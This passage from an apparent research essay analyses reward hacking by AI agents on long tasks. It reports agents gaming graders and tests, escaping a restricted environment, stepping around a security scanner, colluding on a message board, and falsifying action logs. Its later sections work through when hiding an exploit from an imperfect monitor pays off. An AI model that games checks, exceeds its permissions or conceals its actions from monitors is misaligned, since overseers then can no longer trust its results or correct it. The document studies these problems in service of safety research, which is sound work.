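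Agents also have to keep trying long enough to find an exploit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, while the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. This shows persistence, but it isn't a clear case of reward hacking, because the model was following one of two conflicting instructions.

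Another example from the same post is closer to a planned exploit. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. It then found a sequence of actions that the scanner would allow and wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome.

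Some violations on long runs may happen without any plan, simply because the agent has forgotten the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them helped keep its behaviour acceptable for longer.

Agents that can exchange messages can copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, with no earlier work to copy, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In the July incident, agents could therefore have been responding to each other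 as well as to the difficulty of their own tasks.

### Why longer tasks might involve more cheating

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to cheat, even if its chance of cheating at each step stays the same. *SWE-Marathon* lists a median of 2,347 steps for its tasks and 187 for SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to existing software. If an agent has a 1 in 16,000 chance of starting an exploit at each step, it will start at least one in about 14% of 2,347-step runs, close to the rate in *SWE-Marathon*, and in about 1% of 187-step runs. An agent with no foresight could therefore cheat in about twelve times as many runs on the longer tasks.

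An earlier experiment in an appendix to *SpecBench* supports this explanation. Agents repeatedly edited code for graphics processors. Their visible score measured only the speed of that code, but the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks on which the visible score improved but real performance didn't rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The tasks were the same throughout, so harder tasks can't explain the increase. The researchers point out that a single edit can introduce an exploit without any learning over long horizons. A longer search gives the agent more chances to make such an edit, and keeping the best-scoring version preserves it.

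Difficulty is another possible cause, because longer tasks are usually harder. The message-board figures make this plausible, but OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 on the same benchmark when it used the instructions and agent software from its products. An impossible task may give an agent a reason to look for another route, but how often it takes a forbidden one also depends on its instructions and training. OpenAI reports that such behaviour became more common during the training runs behind the main model.

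More reasoning could also increase cheating. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the reasoning budgets, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between cheating and longer reasoning. Still, extra reasoning can help an agent plan further ahead or just let it try more things.

Comparing the lengths of finished runs can be misleading, because cheating can shorten a run. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens with one agent program, Terminus 2, and 4.8 million with another, Codex. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of the failures analysed with Terminus 2 and 24% with Codex. These figures don't show that short runs cause cheating, because the two programs differ in other ways and an agent that finds a shortcut has less work left to do.

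Foresight is harder to establish. The Kubernetes run is good evidence of it, because the agent explained how the grader would act before the grader ran. An agent may also plan without explaining its plan, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

The most sustained effort on record was in the July incident. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part, and that agents worked together for several days to get the scoring program to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. This took much longer than the Kubernetes exploit, but no single agent needed to have planned several days ahead, because each could read what others had left on the message board and add the next step.

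Even an agent that plans an entire exploit may not have learned to do so from long-horizon rewards. As with the price agreement in Vending-Bench, it could be drawing on human writing, in this case about software tests and how to defeat them.

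## Whether training can find and reinforce a long exploit

Premise 3 is that training over long episodes can find and reinforce multi-step exploits. This depends on exploration, because the agent has to complete the exploit at least once during training, and on credit assignment, because the resulting update has to make the setup step more likely as well as the step that earns the reward.

### Finding a sequence by chance

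Suppose an exploit takes five exact choices in a row, each from ten options, and only the complete sequence earns a reward. An agent that picks at random completes it on average once in 100,000 episodes. Each further choice makes success ten times rarer, so the agent completes an exploit of ten choices once in 10 billion episodes.

In the worst case, a cleverer search algorithm does little better than random guessing. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that with A options at each of T steps, for any algorithm there is some environment where it must try half of all possible sequences, about Aᵀ/2 episodes, for an even chance of finding the best policy. With ten options at each of five steps, that is 50,000 episodes, compared with about 69,000 for random guessing.

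Most environments are easier than this. Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every possible situation in 155 of them, including Atari games and small grid worlds, to find what makes some easy to learn. Environments tended to be much easier when the best action now would still be the best if the agent acted at random for the rest of the episode. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

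They generalise the property into a measure called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm has to search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide to which branch is better. This is different from the horizon that a discount factor sets. The amount of experience an agent needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which in most of the 155 environments was far shorter than the episode.

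The number of steps in an exploit can therefore matter less than how much the setup helps an agent that hasn't yet learned the rest. Once all ten tests in the prime-number task are easy, even a careless function has a good chance of passing, so a few attempts are enough to reveal the benefit. Likewise, the slanted loan summaries worked almost as well on a frozen decision-maker early in training. The exploit with five exact choices is much harder to learn, because even after the right first choice, random play reaches the payoff only once in 10,000 attempts.

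The 155 environments are deterministic and last 10 to 200 steps, so the success counts don't apply to coding agents. Language models also start with a lot of relevant knowledge, unlike the agents in these games.

### What a model already knows

If prior knowledge makes each of the five right choices 30% likely, the chance of making all five is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or once in about 411 episodes. A training run of 300,000 episodes would contain about 730 examples of the exploit, compared with three under random choice. The chance still falls exponentially with the number of choices, however, so an exploit that needed ten choices at 30% each would occur only once in about 169,000 episodes.

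The calculation treats the five choices as independent, which probably underestimates how often a language model would complete the exploit. A model that recognises the whole scheme may get all five choices right together, so its success rate could be close to how often it thinks of the scheme and is willing to try it.

Several experiments have deliberately given models this kind of knowledge. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about weaknesses in a coding environment, either in the prompt or through added training documents, and then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses. Two groups have since repeated the experiment on open models.

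Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and hard programming contest problems. The test software had three known weaknesses. A program could end the tests early with a success signal, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a settings file that reports failures as passes. The researchers counted a hack only if the code contained one of these tricks, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

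When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to use them within 500 training steps. Their pass rate on the weak tests rose while their pass rate on the strict check stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed the hacking and made it less common but didn't prevent it. When the models knew about the tricks from documents and the prompt didn't mention hacking, all four still learned to hack, though they didn't all learn the same trick.

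A model can know about a reward hack and still try it so rarely that training has nothing to reinforce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. The models learned what the hacks were, but mostly didn't become more likely to cheat before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models learned to cheat too when the prompt also described the hacks.

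These experiments show that prior knowledge can solve the exploration problem for short exploits, but they don't test long ones. In Hu and colleagues' training, the agent submits its program and any extra files together, so every hack is a single step. Neither group varied the number of steps an exploit needed, so their results don't show how quickly learning becomes harder as exploits get longer.

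### Stepping stones

An agent can also learn a long exploit in stages. Suppose the first three of the five choices earn a small reward on their own. An agent choosing at random finds them once in 1,000 episodes, and after learning them, it needs about 100 more to find the last two. The total is about 1,100 episodes instead of 100,000. Designers use the same principle, called reward shaping, to help agents learn intended tasks, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicts how much shaping helps.

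Learning a simple exploit might lead a model to a more serious one. Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. Models trained on the whole series rewrote their own reward function at a low rate, though none of the earlier tasks had taught them to do so. The experiment is more useful as an early demonstration than as a guide to current models.

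More recent work suggests that this kind of transfer depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used others more often whether or not the researchers asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked. Learning to use one exploit can evidently make a model better at finding others, but these results don't show that the model will combine several exploits into a longer one.

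Simple exploits can also keep an agent from learning longer ones. Suppose a one-step exploit succeeds in one attempt out of ten and earns the same reward as the exploit with five choices at 30% each. The agent will find the short exploit about 41 times for every time it completes the long one. Once it uses the short one every time, the long one would earn it no extra reward. Long exploits should therefore appear mainly where the task is hard to do honestly and developers have already blocked the short exploits. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, so any exploits that remain may be the ones that take more steps.

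### One reward for every token

After an agent has completed an exploit, training has to work out which of its actions to make more likely. Suppose a single reward R arrives at the end of the episode. The simplest policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and J is its expected reward. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action at step *t*, and each ∇ log π term is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. E means an average over episodes, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. The factor (R − b) is the same at every step, so when an episode's reward is above the baseline, the method pushes up the probability of every action in it.

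Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, takes its baseline from several attempts at the same task. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, give its score for each attempt, called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. One succeeds through an exploit and earns 1, and the others fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the gradient for multi-turn agents and shows that every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. In the successful attempt, the exploit's setup and payoff steps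 both get +2.65, and so do the agent's mistakes and its choice of variable names.

Training therefore reinforces the setup without identifying it. Repetition eventually separates the setup from everything else. Suppose half of all attempts begin with a comment that has no effect on the outcome. On average, the successful attempt contributes +2.65 × ½ to this habit and the seven failures contribute −0.38 × 7 × ½, which cancel out. For an early setup action that is in every successful attempt but only 30% of failures, the average total is 2.65 − 0.38 × 7 × 0.3, or about +1.85. Over many groups, the setup action becomes steadily more likely.

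If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing from them. When one attempt in 411 succeeds, about one group in 52 contains a success, and when one in 100,000 succeeds, about one group in 12,500 does. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for honest long tasks, where an agent needs successes to improve but has to improve before it can find many.

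GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. If five of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.77. Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation can give very easy and very hard tasks too much influence, and they consider a version without the division. If a task is impossible to complete honestly, every rewarded attempt is an exploit, and when an agent finds one, training reinforces it unusually strongly.

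### Noise and information

Training needs more repetition to find the decisive action as episodes get longer. In an episode of 100 turns, one turn may have decided the outcome, but the other 99 get the same credit. The effects of those 99 turns cancel out on average, but they add noise to each batch of episodes. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) estimates that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the signal for one action among 100 is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a one-turn task. By that estimate, an agent needs about 100 times as many episodes to average the noise out.

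Long episodes are common. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup where agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. The survey also describes the "echo trap", in which agents trained with one score per episode fall into repetitive behaviour because that score is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

A pass-or-fail reward also carries very little information. Toby Ord makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If the chance of success is *p*, the average information in one result is

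−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a success-or-failure result is highest, at one bit, when the two outcomes are equally likely. It falls to about 0.54 bits when one attempt in eight succeeds, and to about 0.025 bits for an exploit that succeeds once in 411 attempts. An agent may generate a million tokens on a long task to get one such result. By comparison, Ord estimates that a model late in ordinary pre-training, where it predicts the next token of existing text, can learn about 3 bits from every token.

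Ord calls these figures upper limits. A model may learn less in either kind of training, and some bits are more useful than others. Designers can also provide more information per episode by scoring partial success.

Even so, reinforcing an exploit the model already knows can take little information. Picking out one sequence from 100,000 equally likely ones takes about 16.6 bits. If the sequence consists of five choices and the model already makes each one correctly 30% of the time, it takes about 8.7 bits. Teaching a model an unfamiliar skill would presumably take far more. The information limit therefore gives more reason to doubt that training will produce elaborate new exploits than that it will reinforce ones the model can already carry out.

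### Finding the step that mattered

Researchers have developed several ways to give different steps different amounts of credit. The oldest is to train a value function, which predicts the final reward from the current situation. If the prediction rises after an action, the action gets credit immediately, even though the reward comes later. In the example with five choices at 30% each, an accurate value function would give these results during a successful episode:

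| Right choices so far | Chance of completing the exploit | Credit for the latest choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.019 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.063 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.70 |

The last choice gets most of the credit at first, because the agent usually fails even after making the earlier choices correctly. The earlier choices get more credit as the agent improves. If it learned to make the last four choices correctly every time, making the first one correctly would raise its chance of success from 30% to 100%, so that choice would get a credit of 0.70. An agent can therefore learn a long exploit backwards, starting from the last choice.

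An accurate value function is difficult to learn. It has to map thousands of tokens to a reliable number, which Zhang describes as notoriously hard for language models. Long delays before a reward cause problems even in simple environments. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that with temporal-difference learning, which updates each prediction from the next one, the number of updates needed to correct an error can grow exponentially with the delay.

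RUDDER deals with this by redistributing the reward after the episode ends. A neural network with a memory reads the completed episode and predicts the total return at every step. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for the action that caused it. If the prediction jumped when an agent wrote ten trivial tests, the agent would be rewarded at that step for writing them.

One of RUDDER's test tasks resembles a multi-step exploit. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. The best return is 100, but a short-sighted agent would settle for 50. RUDDER learned the task exponentially faster than the other methods as the delay increased. Adding it to PPO sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed it in the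 other 20. The method has trouble with very long sequences, and wrong predictions can create misleading rewards.

Newer methods for language models compare individual turns. An agent making several attempts at a task often returns to the same situation, such as a page of search results in an online shop. Feng and colleagues' method collects the actions the agent took there and compares the discounted returns that followed. In their example, one attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds, while another goes to the next page and fails. The method ranks opening the right item highest, then opening the wrong item, then going to the next page. This is better than giving every action in the successful attempt equal credit, but opening the wrong item still gets some credit for a success it didn't help produce.

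This method improved performance over GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop, an online-shopping task. It added less than 0.002% to the training time. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for whole episodes with credit for individual steps. The balance at each step depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. This approach had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on the same two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues arrange attempts as branching trees, so training can compare the results of different choices at the same point. They report consistent gains in task performance and efficiency.

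Zhang's survey describes a method for single long responses, such as solutions to maths problems. The method removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. It made training 3.4 times as efficient as standard GRPO.

The papers measured these gains on ordinary tasks, but the methods respond to any reward, including reward gained through an exploit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that their method of redistributing rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. If the best policy under the original reward is an exploit, it remains the best, and the agent may find it sooner. *The Horizon Gap* describes work on agents that save notes for later, where a note's value depends on the step that eventually uses it. A method that can credit a useful note could also credit a hint about nationality in a loan summary.

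Some methods score each step separately and add up the scores, which an agent can exploit by producing safe-looking steps that don't help. Zhang's survey describes a method called PURE that instead judges a solution by its worst remaining step, so good scores on other steps can't offset a bad one. This removes one kind of exploit, but only if the scorer recognises the bad step.

Assigning credit to individual actions can also go wrong when a setup step changes something outside the transcript. Zhang proves that if hidden conditions affect the outcome, a method that uses only the text, the action and the reward may be unable to determine whether an action helped or hurt. For instance, an agent might change a file whose contents never appear in the transcript. GRPO would still reinforce the change in successful attempts, because it doesn't estimate each action's contribution.

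A developer could use the same methods to look for exploits. If the predicted return rises sharply when an agent edits a test file or changes a setting, that step is worth inspecting.

### Episodes of a week

The difficulties of exploration and noise support the view that training will mostly teach short exploits. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and worked on the *MONA* paper, makes a related argument about how far ahead agents will learn to look. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers will not train on year-long trajectories, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". In his summary, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, puts the current limit at a week.

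Shah thinks the natural prediction is that models will learn to take opportunities for high reward within that time. They would have no particular reason to develop the much longer-range goals that would make them try to take over the world. Shah doesn't rule out that deception learned on short tasks will generalise to longer ones, but doesn't expect it by default.

This is a good argument against inferring very long-range aims from reward hacking. It is much weaker as an argument against multi-step exploits, and Shah explicitly expects reward hacking within the training period. A coding agent can take thousands of steps in a few hours, so a week is long enough for an early action to increase reward later. The stronger reasons to expect short exploits are that an agent will usually find them first and that longer ones produce fewer successes to learn from.

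For its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of agents from the training runs behind the models involved. In one of the runs, it measured a rise in attempts to probe and exploit surrounding systems. It also found that cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI describes cases where agents earned reward for this behaviour, which can reinforce it. Some of the tasks were faulty, and probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection that the agent expected wasn't working.

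In the vast majority of the cheating, agents simply found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. This can count as a two-step exploit if each command is a step, because the answer changes from task to task and the agent has to look it up before using it. But agents also look things up and use them in honest work, so they hardly need to discover this sequence during training.

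At least one case is a clearer multi-step exploit. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it into its submission, and the resulting reward reinforced the behaviour. Access alone would have earned no reward, but the agent could not have copied the software without it. If the agent gained access and copied the software in separate steps, as seems likely, the exploit passes the removal test.

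Some agents also tried to hide how they had found an answer, mainly from automated graders. OpenAI found no case where tampering with an agent's record of its actions changed the logs that the graders saw. The reward would have been the same without the tampering, so it was not a necessary step.

In other cases, the setup and the reward may have been in different episodes. Agents sometimes left notes in shared systems during training, and other agents found them and began to exchange information. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no credit for a reward that its note earns another agent. OpenAI believes the behaviour arose because the models had learned to cooperate through an official tool, where cooperation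 was rewarded. Limiting episode length therefore doesn't guarantee that every consequence of an agent's behaviour will fall within one episode.

These findings are strong evidence that current training can produce multi-step exploits. They are weaker evidence that training can build long exploits from unfamiliar steps, because the agents could already search, gain access and copy. They also don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because OpenAI compared earlier and later stages of the same training runs, and the models were becoming more capable during those runs. A model that gets better at navigating a computer will also get better at finding answers it isn't supposed to see.

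## When a longer horizon removes an exploit

Some exploits disappear as the horizon grows, even if a longer horizon opens more exploits than it closes, as Premise 4 states. Armstrong's robot, for example, stopped crashing itself once the reward for a box was within its horizon. Short-sightedness can cause exploits outside grid worlds too, because an agent may ignore later harm from its behaviour, or the person judging the agent may score it before seeing the consequences.

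### The boat race

One of the best-known exploits looks like the result of a short planning horizon. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

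Circling scored more than any boat could earn by completing the course in the normal way, so an agent that maximised its score over the whole episode would circle too. The circling therefore doesn't show that nearby points distracted the agent from the finish. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that rewarding the targets "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. Clark and Amodei suggest several remedies, including human demonstrations and human feedback, but not a longer horizon.

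The horizon would matter if the game also paid a bonus for finishing. Suppose circling earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent likes. Racing earns half a point per step for 100 steps, then a bonus of 300, and the episode ends. The returns would be:

| γ | Circling | Finishing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | Circling |
| 0.99 | 100 | 142 | Finishing |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 319 | Circling |

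At γ = 0.9, the bonus is too far away to matter. At 0.99, it makes racing worthwhile, but at 0.999, the endless supply of targets is worth more than any single bonus of that size. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the exploit at first and then restores it, unless the designer also limits episode length.

Changing the reward is a more reliable fix. DeepMind notes that extra rewards for progress can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number to every situation, such as the distance covered along the course, and the agent gains or loses reward as that number changes. A boat that circles back to its starting point loses whatever it gained on the way, so the loop earns nothing overall.

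### Judging advice after its consequences

A short horizon was a cause of the exploit in an experiment with shopping chatbots. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, when they can only guess how useful the advice will be. The chatbot can raise its rating by making people too optimistic about its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing the rater what happened next would help.

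In the simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them before buying one or leaving. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In one version of the experiment, it judged them immediately after the customer's decision, and in the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. The chatbots were based on Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024.

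They measured the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying twice that price scores 0.5.

After training with PPO on immediate judgements, the Llama-2-7B chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. No customer can score below −1, so at least 71% must have bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K when neither did. Training on judgements made after the outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18.

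The researchers then had 200 people deal with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, using replies generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
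| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no sign of the problem.

Hindsight helps because the chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but not what the product turns out to be. Even a poor simulation can provide this protection if its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The average benefit was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, compared with 0.18 when the much larger model simulated them.

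What changed in this experiment was how far ahead the judge could see. A false claim about a television is a single-step exploit, and seeing the outcome gives the judge a better basis for scoring it. Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a judge can still miss. Suppose the judge sees *N* steps of consequences, and the benefit at any one step can vary by at most *R*. When the judge compares two chatbots, the error in the estimated difference between their benefits is at most

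γᴺ⁺¹ · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit falls from 9 when the judge sees no later steps to about 3.1 with 10 later steps and less than 0.05 with 50. This assumes that the judge sees those steps accurately, so an agent that can falsify the consequences can still mislead the judge over a longer horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses sycophancy, a single-step exploit, but brings back the incentive for multi-step exploits. In the loan task, they had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and scored the agent on how that decision turned out. The agents quickly learned to hint at nationality again, which Farquhar and colleagues confirmed by swapping the applicants' nationalities. This happened even though the agents were still trained with a one-step horizon.

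Both results make sense given what the outcomes measured. In the shop, the outcome shows whether the customer got what they wanted. In the loan task, the outcome followed nationality, so rewards based on hindsight favored the summaries that best conveyed nationality.

Hindsight ratings could also fail in the shop if the chatbot could influence how customers saw the outcome. If it also handled complaints and could persuade people that an "8K-ready" television met their requirement, later ratings would reward that persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to score actions by an overseer's forecast and to deal with single-step exploits by other means. That avoids rewarding an agent for arranging good-looking outcomes, but the shopping experiment shows that a forecast can be badly wrong when the agent being judged supplies the information.

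### Penalties that arrive later

An agent may also cheat because the penalty is too far away. Suppose an exploit earns 1 immediately and brings a penalty of 2 after 20 steps, while refraining earns 0. The return from the exploit is

1 − 2γ²⁰

The exploit's value is negative only when γ is above about 0.966, a horizon of about 29 steps. At γ = 0.9, the penalty counts as 0.24, so the exploit is worth 0.76. At γ = 0.99, the penalty counts as 1.64 and the exploit is worth −0.64, so the longer horizon removes the exploit without any change to the reward.

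That calculation assumes the penalty is certain. If a monitor catches only half of all exploits, the average penalty is 1 before discounting. An agent with γ below 1 will then prefer the exploit however long its horizon is.

The agent may also be able to hide what it did. Suppose hiding costs 0.3 immediately and reduces the chance of a penalty from 100% to 10%. A hidden exploit is then worth 0.7 − 0.2γ²⁰, which is never less than 0.5. Hiding becomes worthwhile when γ is above about 0.914, well before the open exploit stops paying. As the horizon grows, the agent switches from cheating openly to cheating secretly, and it never reaches the point where refraining is best. Less effective hiding gives a different result:

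| Chance of penalty after hiding | Cheats openly | Cheats and hides it | Refrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | γ below 0.966 | Never | γ above 0.966 |
| 50% | γ below 0.942 | γ from 0.942 to 0.982 | γ above 0.982 |
| 10% | γ below 0.914 | γ above 0.914 | Never |

At γ = 0.966, the open exploit no longer yields a net gain. A hidden exploit yields 1 minus the reward lost by hiding it minus the remaining chance of a penalty. If the lost reward and the chance add up to less than 1, the horizon that deters open cheating also makes hiding worthwhile.

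If hiding takes a separate step, the longer horizon turns a single-step exploit into a multi-step one. For an agent with γ = 1, cheating without hiding loses 1 and hiding without cheating loses 0.3, but doing both gains 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't hide, because it would lose 0.3 to avoid a discounted penalty of only about 0.22. An overseer might prefer this more short-sighted agent, since open cheating is easier to find and correct. The difference between the agents disappears if the monitor imposes its penalty in the same step as the exploit, because even a one-step agent then benefits from avoiding the penalty.

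In this calculation, a longer horizon works like a heavier penalty because both make the penalty count for more, so experiments with different penalties can provide indirect evidence about horizons. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models learned an exploit despite light, infrequent penalties, without first learning to evade the monitor. Stronger penalties suppressed more of the cheating. But the paper also reports that models can learn to evade monitors during training, and it warns that evasion may become the main thing they learn if the monitor dominates the reward.

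*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this incentive for agents that earn rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, when it should be evidence of what the developers want. More training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place. The analysis is about reward optimisation in general, not horizons, but a penalty in a later step creates an incentive to evade the monitor only if training counts that penalty.

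Whether hiding is the best choice also depends on what the agent could earn honestly. In the example, refraining earns nothing, as it would on an impossible task. If honest work earned 0.6, an agent with γ = 1 would choose it over a hidden exploit worth 0.5. Using a simple model of reinforcement learning, Hochberg (2026) similarly finds in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalties can restore honest effort on tasks the system is confident it can solve, but can replace open cheating with hidden cheating on other tasks. As an alternative to penalties, Hochberg examines rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task, which makes refraining more valuable.

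A developer can also increase the penalty, but this works only if some evidence survives. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty above 7 would deter an agent with γ = 1 from the hidden exploit in the example. If hiding destroyed all the evidence, the exploit would be worth 0.7 however large the penalty was. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It also shows that stronger auditing can reduce the chance of catching an agent that still cheats, because the agent puts more effort into hiding.

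OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a real example of agents preparing for a later check. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents had already obtained the benchmark's answers by unauthorised means. But the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had found those answers, although OpenAI's grader never performed one. They therefore kept attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check, and some developed ways to falsify a record of their commands.

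An agent that ignored later checks would have had no reason to continue after obtaining an answer. In this case, looking further ahead led to more unauthorised behaviour, although the agents expected at worst to be disqualified and lose only the credit for the task. This is evidence about the agents' own planning, not about the optimisation horizon used in their training.

### Accuracy and influence

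The effect of a longer horizon depends largely on whether the later reward is more accurate than the earlier one, and whether the agent can influence the later reward without doing the work. Anyone who tried to compile a new program with the fake C compiler in *SpecBench* would soon find that it didn't work. If training also counted complaints from users, a longer horizon would make this exploit less attractive. But if the same agent handled the complaints, it could mark them as resolved without fixing the compiler, and a longer horizon would give it a reason to do so.

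Extending the horizon does little to remove an exploit unless the reward also becomes more accurate. With a longer horizon, the boat in CoastRunners would only have collected more points from the same targets. *SpecBench* reports smaller gaps for stronger models, which suggests that more capable agents may have less need for some exploits, though that is an effect of ability and not of the horizon.

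Premise 4 is most plausible for long tasks that end with an automated score, when the agent can access the verifier or the records the verifier uses. It is least plausible when later consequences expose bad work and the agent can't alter the evidence.

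## Training with a deliberately short horizon

If training reinforces a setup step only because of the reward that comes later, a designer can remove that reinforcement by not counting later rewards. But honest work also needs early steps that are only useful later, and an agent trained only on immediate rewards would not learn to take those either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which shortens the optimisation horizon and has an overseer approve steps based on their expected long-term value.

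### How the method works

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges each action by the whole return, while fully myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, rₜ. MONA then adds an approval reward, Aₜ, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task:

rₜ + Aₜ

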